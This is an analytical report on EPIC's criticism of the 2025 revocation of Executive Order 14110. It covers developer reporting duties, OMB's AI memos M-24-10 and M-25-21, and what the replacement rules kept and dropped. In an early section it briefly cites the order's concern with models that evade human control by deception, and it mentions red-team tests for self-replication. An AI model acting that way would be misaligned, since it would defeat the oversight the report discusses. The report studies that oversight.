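# EPIC's condemnation of the January 2025 revocation of Executive Order 14110

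## What did Executive Order 14110 require, and how was it revoked?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a public interest research and advocacy group that has worked in Washington since 1994. On 31 January 2025, EPIC condemned President Trump's removal of the safeguards in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed fifteen months earlier to govern artificial intelligence. In March, it joined a coalition that asked the White House budget office to keep the rules on federal agencies' use of AI.

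President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. Cancelling an order may not undo everything officials did to carry it out, because they may have had other legal authority for those actions, and in this case they had quite a lot.

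### What Biden asked of AI developers

Most of the order's 36 pages assign tasks to federal officials, with deadlines. Its main demand on companies is in section 4.2, where Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the most powerful models. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense.

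The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models": broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that pose, or that someone could easily modify to pose, a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were models that help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, that automate powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control by deception. That description is hard to apply to a model nobody has finished building. As a stopgap, until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, Biden drew the line by computing power. The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, had to report those too. (Running flat out, such a cluster would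 need a million seconds, a little under twelve days, to reach the 10²⁶ line.)

A company above the threshold had to tell the government its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), how it protected those weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to find dangerous flaws. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, wrote guidance for such tests, the company had to report any results it already had on bioweapons, software exploits, the manipulation of real or virtual events, and self-replication. These were duties to disclose, and nothing in section 4.2 let an official block a model that did badly.

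### What Biden asked of federal agencies

On civil rights, Biden mostly asked for reports and guidance. The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, from sentencing to predictive policing. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the housing department had 180 days to do the same for tenant screening. The health department had to publish a plan for states that use algorithms to run public benefits, covering notice to recipients and appeals to human reviewers. Biden only "encouraged" independent regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to act. Such guidance explains how existing law, such as the Fair Housing Act, applies to new software, without adding prohibitions.

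EPIC later asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to keep the rules that came out of section 10.1, which covered the government's own use of AI. Biden gave OMB, the White House office whose memos bind federal agencies, 150 days to issue them. OMB did so on the last day, 28 March 2024, in memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A second memo, M-24-18, set rules for buying AI that October.

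### How an OMB memo binds an agency

M-24-10 is an OMB memo, not a statute or regulation, and one commenter on the draft doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using AI that broke the memo's rules. OMB answered in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it to issue a memo on agencies' use of AI, and that the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required it to find a means of ensuring the "appropriate use and protection of privacy and Government data". It also cited its much older authority to set binding policy on how agencies manage information and technology.

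The words OMB quoted from the 2022 act come from a subsection that is largely about AI contracts, so they only weakly support a general power to switch systems off. The older authority over information policy supports that power better. Still, OMB plainly wasn't relying on Executive Order 14110 alone. The order left out independent regulatory agencies, but OMB covered them in M-24-10 anyway because the definition of "agency" in both statutes includes them.

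In practice, "binding" means that an agency answers to OMB. Some commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in advance. OMB wrote that the memo governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for anyone else, so the public cannot enforce it. Someone harmed by an agency's software would have to sue under some other law, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process.

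### The terms of M-24-10

M-24-10 required agencies to list their AI uses, such as software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud, in a public AI use case inventory updated at least once a year. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to keep an inventory, and other agencies could leave out uses that the law barred them from disclosing. The memo did not apply to AI in national security systems. Each agency also had to publish a plan for complying with the memo.

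The agency then had to decide whether the software fell into either of two categories. OMB defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or entity that has a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It defined safety-impacting AI as AI whose output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

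"Principal basis" leaves some room for argument. An agency could say that its staff only glance at the fraud score before making up their own minds. OMB made such arguments harder by listing uses that it presumed to be in one category or the other whenever AI controls or "significantly influences" the outcome. The list includes fraud detection in government services, facial recognition in law enforcement, risk assessments in immigration cases, and the safety controls of dams and electrical grids.

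OMB required minimum risk management practices for AI in either category, including an impact assessment, testing in real-world conditions and continued monitoring. Where rights were at stake, it also required further steps against discrimination. An agency that had not put the practices in place by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the AI until it had done so, unless OMB had granted it an extension of up to a year.

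The Chief AI Officer, whom each agency had to appoint to oversee its use of AI, could also exempt a use from the practices. After a documented risk assessment, the officer could decide that a use on OMB's list did not meet the definition. The officer could instead waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

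This is a lot of discretion for one person, particularly as OMB also made the Chief AI Officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency and let agencies give the post to an existing technology chief. Some commenters wanted time limits on waivers, or no waivers at all. OMB kept the waivers but required the officer to recertify each one every year and, so far as the law allowed, publish a summary of the reasons for it.

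### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) described this as a campaign promise kept. He revoked it through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which lists 78 Biden orders and memoranda, with the AI order fifty-ninth. The reasons given at the top of the list concern diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and don't mention AI.

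Trump revoked Executive Order 14091, an earlier Biden order on racial equity, in the same list. Biden had tied the civil rights part of Executive Order 14110 to that order, and OMB had taken M-24-10's definitions of "equity", "algorithmic discrimination" and "underserved communities" from it. From that day, agencies were working under a memo whose key terms on discrimination referred to a revoked order.

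By then agencies had done most of what Biden had asked. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the outgoing administration had reported meeting all but a few deadlines that fell in 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) says the repeal ended the order without addressing what agencies had done under it. Trump cancelled none of those actions himself, but he did address them in section 3(b), which told the heads of two White House councils to review all actions under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

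Trump gave his reasons on AI three days later, on 23 January, in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump wrote that keeping the country's lead required AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that certain existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation". He did not name a provision of Executive Order 14110 that had been such a barrier, or give an example of one. (The opening section also has the new order revoking existing policies. Its operative sections revoke nothing; they refer to Executive Order 14110 as already revoked.)

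Section 5 required three White House advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the old order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy or might obstruct it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those items, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If that would take time, they had to offer every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime.

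Trump separately gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise its memos M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary" to fit the new policy. He did not suspend either memo while OMB worked on it.

### What outlived the revocation

Biden's requirement that AI developers report their safety tests had the least legal support left after the revocation. It was a presidential instruction to the Commerce Department, and the two statutes behind M-24-10 cover only the government's own AI, so neither required companies to do so.

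The rules for agencies in M-24-10 stayed in force for another 73 days, until OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. Agencies' December 2024 deadline had already passed, so throughout that period they still had to apply the minimum practices, obtain an extension or a waiver, or switch the system off.

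OMB also could not have withdrawn its memo without replacing it. The AI in Government Act, in a passage that appears in the U.S. Code as *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required OMB to send the head of each agency a memo on the use of AI. It also required agencies to publish their compliance plans. But the act did not guarantee prompt guidance. The memo was due within 270 days of 27 December 2020, or by September 2021, and OMB issued M-24-10 two and a half years after that, once Biden had set his own deadline.

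The duty to keep inventories had two legal bases besides Biden's order. One was Executive Order 13960, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), which Trump signed in December 2020. It set out nine principles for agencies' AI, including that it be lawful, accurate and regularly monitored, and required each agency to publish a yearly inventory of its non-classified, non-sensitive uses. Agencies also had to plan to fix or retire any AI that did not conform. This was a precursor to OMB's stop-use rule, but weaker, because agencies only had to "strive" to carry out those plans, within existing resources. The revocation list of 20 January 2025 contained only Biden's actions, so Trump's order stayed in force.

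The other support was the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022. It now appears in the notes to the U.S. Code section *Responsibility of Director*. The act requires OMB to make agencies keep inventories of their current and planned AI uses and, as far as practicable, publish them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

The coalition that EPIC joined relied on these texts. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep gov’t agency AI inventory* reports that the groups argued the two statutes mandate both the inventories and the minimum practices. They were right about the inventories but claimed too much about the practices. Congress required a memo, but OMB created the stop-use rule and the December 2024 deadline and could rewrite them. OMB also added, and could change, the most useful part of the inventories, the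 marking of which systems affect rights or safety, since the 2022 act requires only a list of uses.

The inventories continued. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the 2022 act, Executive Order 13960 and M-25-21 as its authorities, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. But Congress limited the statutory duty to five years from early 2023, so it lapses around February 2028 unless renewed.

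## What did EPIC object to, and how strong was its argument?

On 31 January 2025, EPIC responded to Trump's orders with a statement of four short paragraphs. EPIC (2025) called the removal of Biden's order "irresponsible" and typical of an "all-gas, no-brakes approach to AI" that tech leaders close to the President support. It argued that there was no evidence that "basic transparency, reporting, and risk acknowledgement" had held back the spread of AI, but "extensive evidence" that existing AI was already doing significant harm to individuals, communities and society. It said that removing the requirements "with no alternative protections proposed" would make those harms worse.

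EPIC said that the order Trump signed on 23 January overturned Biden's order, but Trump had revoked Biden's order three days earlier. The White House's fact sheet on the new order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), contains the same mistake, so it is hard to blame EPIC for it. EPIC was more misleading about what agencies now had to do. It wrote that Trump was calling on them to undo "any policies or procedures complying with the order", but he had told them to undo, as appropriate, whatever conflicted with his new policy, so a good deal could survive.

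The statement is also vague about which requirements EPIC had in mind. "Reporting" suggests the duties Biden placed on AI developers, while "transparency" and "risk acknowledgement" could as easily mean agencies' inventories and impact assessments. The statement doesn't mention civil rights, or agencies' own use of AI, as a separate concern. The list of EPIC's AI work at the end includes its appearances at state hearings, its scorecard for AI bills, its reports on generative AI and its comments on international regulation. It leaves out the 36 pages of comments EPIC had sent OMB on the draft of M-24-10, and the review of agencies' compliance it had published ten weeks earlier. The strength of EPIC's argument depends on which requirements it meant.

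### Had the rules held AI back?

In its fact sheet, the White House called Biden's demands on companies "unnecessarily burdensome" and predicted that they "would stifle private sector innovation". EPIC replied to a broader claim, that "any safety measures stifle innovation", which it said could be true only if AI developers were "fundamentally non-innovative". EPIC's jibe is good, but the White House had objected only to Biden's measures.

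Still, the White House gave no more evidence for the narrower claim in its fact sheet than Trump had in the order. It named no company that had delayed or dropped a model and gave no figure for the cost. It said Biden's order had already "hampered" companies' ability to innovate, so after fifteen months an example should have been easy to find if there was one.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regular version of the reporting duty in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, developers above the 10²⁶ threshold and owners of the largest computing clusters would tell the department what they planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The department estimated that this would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs. It thought that zero to 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that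 the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Until then it had collected the information through a single mandatory survey, issued in January 2024.

These figures are the department's own, and paperwork may not have been companies' main worry. The department called the information "extremely sensitive" and expected the number of companies to grow. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the thresholds could burden open-source projects and hinder innovation while missing some high-performing models. That is a reasonable worry, but it is a forecast about a rule that had not taken effect.

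So EPIC was right about the lack of evidence, at least where developers were concerned. But this is weak support for its argument, because the duty was so light and reached so few models that it could hardly have slowed the spread of AI. We can infer that this rule was a small burden, but we can infer very little about the stronger rules EPIC wanted.

EPIC could have used a better figure for agencies. Two weeks before its statement, the federal chief information officer reported in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025) that agencies had more than doubled their AI use in a year, to over 1,700 uses. FedScoop gives 710 for the year before. The increase suggests that Biden's approach had not held agencies back, though some of it probably reflects better counting, since FedScoop also notes that earlier inventories were inconsistent and that the Biden administration had expanded the process for 2024.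 The count also can't show how much the minimum practices burdened agencies, because agencies did not need to have them in place until 1 December, by which time most of the growth must already have happened.

The most specific complaints came in March from the software industry's trade association. BSA (2025) asked OMB to stop making vendors disclose sensitive proprietary information. It also asked OMB to drop a requirement in M-24-18 that vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version of a system, which it said kept improved versions from being released. Someone could check whether the requirements imposed these burdens. BSA also wanted simpler impact assessments and a narrower set of high-risk uses, under a single framework, but it did not ask OMB to abolish risk management.

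### Existing harms and the missing alternative

EPIC gave no examples of harm in its statement, although it had described several in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), which it sent to OMB about the draft of M-24-10. Michigan abandoned a $47 million unemployment insurance system after litigation revealed thousands of false fraud accusations, then paid Deloitte $59 million for a replacement. NIST studied 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers and found that most performed differently for different demographic groups.

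This is good evidence that AI does harm, but it is hard to connect to the revocation. The Michigan system belonged to a state, and M-24-10 covers only federal agencies. The reports Biden wanted from developers concerned bioweapons, cyberattacks and similar threats, and would not have caught a faulty fraud detector. M-24-10's minimum practices were the federal rules best suited to catching one, and they were still in force when EPIC wrote.

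EPIC's complaint that Trump had proposed no alternative was fair as it applied to developers. Executive Order 14179 did not replace the safety reports. Trump did ask for an AI action plan within 180 days, by 22 July 2025, but the plan was meant to carry out his policy of American dominance in AI, and he did not ask for it to include any particular protections.

The complaint was unfair as it applied to agencies. Trump had ordered OMB to revise both of its memos, and Fortune (2025) had reported this on 24 January, a week before EPIC's statement. EPIC could have correctly answered that an order to remove barriers does not guarantee protection, but M-24-10 still applied in the meantime, so no alternative was needed yet.

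### The March letter to OMB

Five weeks later, on 6 March 2025, EPIC (2025) announced that it had signed a coalition letter about the rules for agencies to Russell Vought, the director of OMB. The American Civil Liberties Union led the coalition, and its letter with twelve other groups (ACLU, 2025) is much more precise than EPIC's January statement. The groups asked OMB to keep two sets of provisions in M-24-10: the AI use case inventories and related duties to inform the public, and the minimum practices for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI.

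As part of its duties to inform the public under M-24-10, an agency had to tell people when its use of AI led it to deny them benefits or treat a transaction as fraudulent, and give them information about appeals. The coalition linked this requirement to due process, the constitutional principle that the government must give people notice and a chance to object before it takes away their liberty or property.

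The coalition gave three reasons for keeping the provisions. It said AI was already widespread in government, so the public needed transparency to curb violations of free speech, civil liberties and civil rights. It also said that federal law mandated the provisions and that Trump had established their predecessors in his first term.

The coalition overstated its legal case for the minimum practices, which OMB had created and could rewrite. Its argument about discrimination was stronger. It quoted the AI in Government Act, in which Congress told OMB to identify "best practices for identifying, assessing, and mitigating any discriminatory impact or bias". The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reads the act in much the same way and lists best practices on discrimination among the things that OMB's guidance must contain. OMB therefore could not lawfully leave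 the subject out entirely. EPIC's own summary was more careful than the letter, describing the provisions as "undergirded by existing federal law".

EPIC's appeal to Trump's first term was shrewder. In Executive Order 13960, Trump had told agencies to seek uses of AI where the "benefits of doing so significantly outweigh the risks". OMB wrote in M-24-10 that agencies should not use AI if "the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks". The two tests are nearly the same. The White House had also just taken credit for Trump's 2020 action in its January fact sheet, so OMB could not easily call the principle a Biden invention.

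The coalition also relied on a 2020 OMB memo, M-21-06, which gives its argument less support. The memo guides agencies on regulating other people's AI, and the White House fact sheet describes the first term's regulatory guidance as covering AI development "in the private sector". The 2020 order had also not achieved much by itself. Stanford RegLab, which studies how government works, notes that earlier assessments had found "weak and inconsistent implementation" of that order and other early AI directives. Trump's first-term record supported keeping the principle, but a return to first-term practice would have been a step down.

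In much of the rest of the letter, the coalition appealed to the new administration's priorities. It argued that AI that harms people is also ineffective, and so wastes taxpayers' money. It suggested that OMB could improve the inventories by making them machine-readable. But it gave no example of a system that an agency had fixed or stopped because of M-24-10.

(A second letter went to OMB on the same day. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) asked only for the inventories to continue at their existing level of detail. EPIC did not sign it, but the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, which has the same initials, did.)

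### What EPIC had said about the Biden rules

EPIC had been more critical while Biden was in office. Its December 2023 comments praised the draft's minimum practices as "a strong mechanism for mitigating AI harms". It liked the impact assessments before deployment, the independent testing and the option for people to choose a human instead. But it feared that because the practices were demanding, agencies and contractors would try to avoid them, either by deciding that a system fell outside both categories or by granting waivers liberally.

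One of EPIC's examples was software that sends notices to people applying for benefits. Such software doesn't decide who qualifies, so an agency could classify it as harmless. But if a notice arrives late or contains an error, the applicant may miss the deadline for an appeal. EPIC proposed requiring a few basic practices for all federal AI, along with independent oversight of how agencies classified their systems.

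EPIC had reason to doubt that agencies would police themselves. Since 2002, federal law has required them to publish privacy impact assessments for many of their information systems, and EPIC had found that the FBI, the Census Bureau and the Postal Service, among others, had failed to publish required assessments. If agencies neglected a duty that Congress had written into law, they were unlikely to follow an OMB memo without some pressure. EPIC warned that "OMB guidance without compliance is ineffective" and was among those who asked OMB to tie budget approvals to compliance.

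EPIC had a similar fear about the exemption for national security systems. It pointed to a State Department database of visa and passport records that intelligence agencies can also consult. A broad reading of the exemption could remove the whole database from the rules, including the facial recognition that the department uses for ordinary consular work. EPIC wanted OMB to exempt only the uses that served national security.

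EPIC did not think that risk management was enough for some kinds of AI. It asked OMB to prohibit, or presume to be noncompliant, emotion recognition, social scoring, the use of physical features to infer people's traits, and facial recognition that searches for one face among many. EPIC argued that facial expressions do not reliably reveal emotions, so emotion recognition rests on a false premise that testing cannot fix. OMB instead put emotion detection on its list of uses presumed to affect rights, so agencies could use it after following the minimum practices. In March 2025 the coalition cited that item as an example of what M-24-10 covered, and called the memo a "functional, effective compromise". EPIC could consistently defend the testing requirement after failing to win a ban, but the requirement was its second choice.

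EPIC also objected to how strongly Biden's OMB promoted AI. The draft told agencies to "remove barriers to the use of AI", and EPIC wanted OMB to delete or rewrite the phrase. It complained that most of the section on innovation "does work for AI companies" by legitimizing their products. Trump later used much the same phrase in the title of Executive Order 14179. He pushed adoption harder than Biden had and said less about the risks, but EPIC had seen the start of that approach in Biden's draft.

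### Were the safeguards working?

EPIC's November 2024 review was harsher. M-24-10 had given agencies until 23 September to publish their compliance plans. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, found plans from 31 of 50 agencies (62 percent, though the main text says "about half"). The one trend she welcomed was that many agencies had adopted NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Otherwise, she found most of the plans abstract, and some did little more than repeat M-24-10. For instance, when asked to describe barriers to responsible AI and its steps to remove them, the Securities and Exchange Commission said it planned to set up a working group to identify barriers.

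Her best example is from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department's latest inventory listed a mental health app that runs in the background on veterans' phones and records which apps they use, how often and for how long, but its compliance plan did not mention the app. Tobin-Miyaji concluded that the department either did not realize the app was rights-impacting or was "willfully hiding pertinent information". She was similarly suspicious about Insight, a Social Security tool that checks disability decisions. A more ordinary explanation is that OMB had asked for the plans to describe how agencies would follow the memo, and agencies had until December to publish new inventories marking which uses affected rights. She was partly faulting the plans for lacking information that was due in another document ten days later.

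Her main finding is better supported. In January 2025, Stanford researchers reviewed the agencies' compliance plans and appointments of Chief AI Officers. FedScoop quotes their conclusion that governance was still "hindered by limited transparency, resource constraints, and inconsistencies in meeting mandates".

According to the federal Chief Information Officers Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, agencies had identified 227 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses of AI by 16 December 2024, and OMB had given them up to an extra year to apply the minimum practices to 206 of those uses. The other 21 needed no extra time, though some may have had waivers. The practices that agencies most often asked to postpone included independent evaluations and impact assessments, two of the measures EPIC had praised most.

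An agency needed an extension even if it had only one practice left to finish, so the extensions make agencies look further behind than they were. Martorana reported that by the same date agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out. These figures don't show how thorough the assessments were or whether agencies changed anything as a result. Even so, agencies had done a lot of work they probably wouldn't have done without M-24-10.

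EPIC's January statement predicted that removing the safeguards would make harms worse, which makes sense only if the safeguards were already preventing some harm or soon would. The statement did not claim that they were working, and EPIC's own review is poor support for the first possibility, since it had found little sign that agencies knew how they would apply the rules. The extensions are better support for the second. Agencies had told OMB how they would reduce the risks in the meantime, and most had until some point in 2025 to finish. A new administration could choose whether to hold them to that, and on this point EPIC had good reason to worry in January. Neither its statement nor the coalition's letter to OMB, which had granted the extensions, mentioned them.

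## What did the replacement memos keep, change and drop?

On 3 April 2025 OMB rescinded M-24-10 and issued M-25-21, which gave agencies 365 days to document that their riskiest AI followed the minimum practices. Uses that OMB had granted an extension under M-24-10 would have had to comply by 1 December 2025 at the latest, but now had until 3 April 2026.

Otherwise, M-25-21 is closer to M-24-10 than Trump's talk of removing barriers might suggest, and it reuses whole passages. The table compares the two texts as OMB first issued them.

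| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Public inventory | Yearly, marking uses that affect rights or safety, plus totals for uses left out | Yearly, with details left to OMB's instructions; no totals for uses left out |
| Chief AI Officer | Required | Required |
| AI under extra rules | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| When a listed use is presumed to qualify | If AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | If AI serves as "a principal basis" for the decision |
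| Who may decide that a listed use does not qualify | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a documented risk assessment | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| Who may waive a practice | Only the Chief AI Officer | Only the Chief AI Officer |
| Publication of those decisions and waivers | A summary of each, with reasons | A summary of each, with reasons |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if limited and certified |
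| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026, with no provision for extensions |
| AI that does not comply | Stop using it | Stop using it |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required; benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks | Required; adds costs and a signature accepting the risk, but no balancing test |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least yearly | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
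| Training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Appeals | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups and mitigate harmful ones | No separate duty; covered in the impact assessment and monitoring |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | Absent |
| Opt-out | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Absent, except in pilots where possible |

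### What OMB kept

The waiver rules hardly changed. The Chief AI Officer still has to make the same written finding, tell OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year. EPIC had warned in 2023 that agencies might grant waivers liberally, but OMB did not make them easier to get.

OMB also changed the impact assessment to require a named official's signature accepting the risk. This could make it easier to hold someone responsible if the system fails. But OMB told agencies to let officials accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level", and encouraged them to pick officials who answer for the results the AI is meant to deliver. The signer may therefore be someone who wants the tool for their own program. Before the official signs, a reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the AI must comment on the assessment, but the signer does not have to follow the advice.

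OMB dropped M-24-10's test of benefits against risks from the assessment, but it does tell agencies in M-25-21 to follow Executive Order 13960, which has a very similar test. The coalition's appeal to Trump's first term therefore partly worked, because the principle survives in the weaker order but not in the memo that contains the stop-use rule.

OMB kept the inventories but dropped the yearly totals for AI uses that agencies did not list individually. M-24-10 had required agencies to publish these totals, including for uses at the Defense Department, and to say how many of the uses affected rights or safety. The totals were the public's only regular measure under that memo of how much AI the inventories left out.

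### When AI counts as high-impact

Merging the two categories gave BSA the single framework it had asked for. The appeals requirement now covers the whole merged category, whereas M-24-10 had applied it only to rights-impacting AI. But the new definition leaves out some harms that were previously covered, such as harm to the climate or environment.

A more important change is in the list of uses that OMB presumes to be covered. M-24-10 already had "principal basis" in both definitions, but it presumed a listed use was covered if AI would merely "significantly influence" the outcome. That presumption could apply when a caseworker weighs a risk score along with four other things, because the score may well influence the outcome significantly without being a principal basis for it.

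In M-25-21, OMB limited the presumption to listed uses where AI already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. That is usually the hardest part of the definition to establish, and the presumption no longer helps establish it. The presumption can now settle only whether the decision has a significant enough effect, which few people would dispute for asylum or disability benefits.

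OMB confirmed in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision on a listed subject without being high-impact, if its output is not a principal basis. It is less clear whether an agency that reaches this conclusion has to tell anyone. OMB required written notice to the Chief AI Officer, and a public summary, when an official determines that a use in the listed categories is not high-impact. An agency could reply that a use without a principal basis was never in those categories, so it had no determination to publish. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official at any time, but has to know about the tool first. (OMB did rule out one easy excuse: AI can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision.)

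The list is also shorter. OMB removed emotion detection, which EPIC had wanted it to ban, and the separate entries for voting infrastructure, student monitoring and child custody recommendations. These uses can still be high-impact if they meet the definition, but they are no longer presumed to be.

### The Insight tool

Insight, a Social Security Administration tool, is a good test of the new wording. The Social Security Administration (2024) describes it as decision support software for officials who decide disability cases at hearings and on appeal. It analyzes the text of a decision and other case data, then alerts the official to possible quality problems to fix before the case moves on. The federal data catalogue's entry for *INSIGHT* adds that it uses machine learning. Both memos exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so the use of machine learning brings Insight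 within their scope.

In November 2024, Tobin-Miyaji argued for EPIC that Insight was rights-impacting because it affects access to benefits. She cited a report in which the agency's inspector general found that appeals office analysts use Insight when recommending whether to affirm, modify, reverse or send back a judge's decision. In the same report, 20 percent of the surveyed staff who used Insight said its flags had accuracy problems.

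This is a good reason to want Insight tested, but it doesn't show that Insight's output is a principal basis for any decision. A tool can affect access to benefits without meeting that test. Under M-24-10, EPIC could have relied instead on the list, which included decisions about eligibility for critical government services. A flag that leads an analyst to recommend sending a case back plausibly "significantly influences" the outcome. If so, Insight would have been rights-impacting unless the Chief AI Officer documented why it was not.

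M-25-21 still lists deciding benefit claims, but a tool is no longer covered just because it influences those decisions. Suppose a judge drafts a denial, Insight flags a passage that seems to contradict the medical evidence, and the judge rereads the evidence and corrects the draft. The agency could say that the judge based the correction on the evidence and that Insight only pointed to it. That argument would be strong for any checking tool whose users verify what it flags.

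The argument is weaker in the appeals office. If analysts look mainly at what Insight flags, and the officials above them usually accept their recommendations, the flags could be "a" principal basis for sending a case back, since the phrase allows for more than one. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the new purchasing memo M-25-22, Vought (2025) paraphrased the same definition as "the primary basis", a test Insight would almost certainly fail. But he also wrote that the term has the meaning given in M-25-21, so that memo's looser wording should prevail.

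Insight can also fail to flag an error, leaving a wrong denial in place. It is then hard to say that any output was the basis for the decision. OMB recognized in both memos that AI can cause harm when it "silently declines to take an action", but included this in its general account of risks, not in its definition of the AI subject to extra rules.

On the same facts, M-24-10 probably covered Insight by default. M-25-21 probably does not cover judges' use of Insight on their own drafts, and whether it covers the appeals office's use is debatable. The Social Security Administration decides this itself, and publishes its M-25-21 compliance plan and inventory on its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security* ("super intelligence" is the page's term for AI). None of the minimum practices, including accuracy testing, apply to a tool outside the category.

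### Pilots and the extra year

M-24-10 exempted AI from the minimum practices only while an agency was evaluating a product it might buy or testing a system under controlled conditions. M-25-21 exempts pilot programs, which can involve real cases. The pilot must be of "limited scale and duration", and the Chief AI Officer must certify it. The agency must let people who may interact with the AI opt in and out "when possible", and must still apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

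A small trial may be the best way to find out whether a system works, and an agency might never run one if it had to finish every assessment first. But OMB set no limit on how many people a pilot could cover or how many months it could last. It also did not require agencies to publish the certifications, although they must publish waivers. A wrong decision on a benefit claim does the claimant as much harm in a pilot as in a full program.

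The new deadline affected many more systems. OMB put the duty to stop using non-compliant AI in the same paragraph as the 365-day limit, so the natural reading is that agencies did not have to stop using an existing system before 3 April 2026. For AI already in use, this in effect suspended a rule that had applied since December 2024. Agencies had less leeway with new systems, because OMB also required them to complete an impact assessment "before deploying" high-impact AI.

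### What OMB dropped

OMB's M-24-10 required agencies to check whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that reduced equity. An agency that could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination had to stop using the AI for decisions. Agencies also had to keep monitoring for discrimination after deployment.

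M-25-21 has no separate duty of this kind. The impact assessment must describe any data about legally protected groups and any planned measures against harms "such as unlawful discrimination". Agencies must also monitor for effects that may violate civil rights law. But an agency could do all this without comparing a system's error rates for different groups, the method NIST used to find the differences in facial recognition that EPIC cited in 2023.

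OMB also narrowed its description of discrimination. M-24-10 listed outputs that "have a discriminatory effect" among the sources of risk. The corresponding item in M-25-21 is outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". A fraud detector that doesn't use race as an input, but wrongly flags one racial group twice as often as another, clearly fits the first description and only arguably fits the second.

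The AI in Government Act instructs OMB to identify best practices on discriminatory impact. The replacement memos make a few references to unlawful discrimination, so OMB can argue that it did not omit the subject, but those references are a weak response to the instruction.

OMB also dropped the requirement to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, although the coalition had asked OMB to keep it. Other laws may still entitle someone to a letter saying that an agency has denied their claim, but M-25-21 doesn't require the agency to tell them that AI played a part. The memo keeps the right to human review and appeal, but people who don't know that AI was involved are less likely to challenge its errors.

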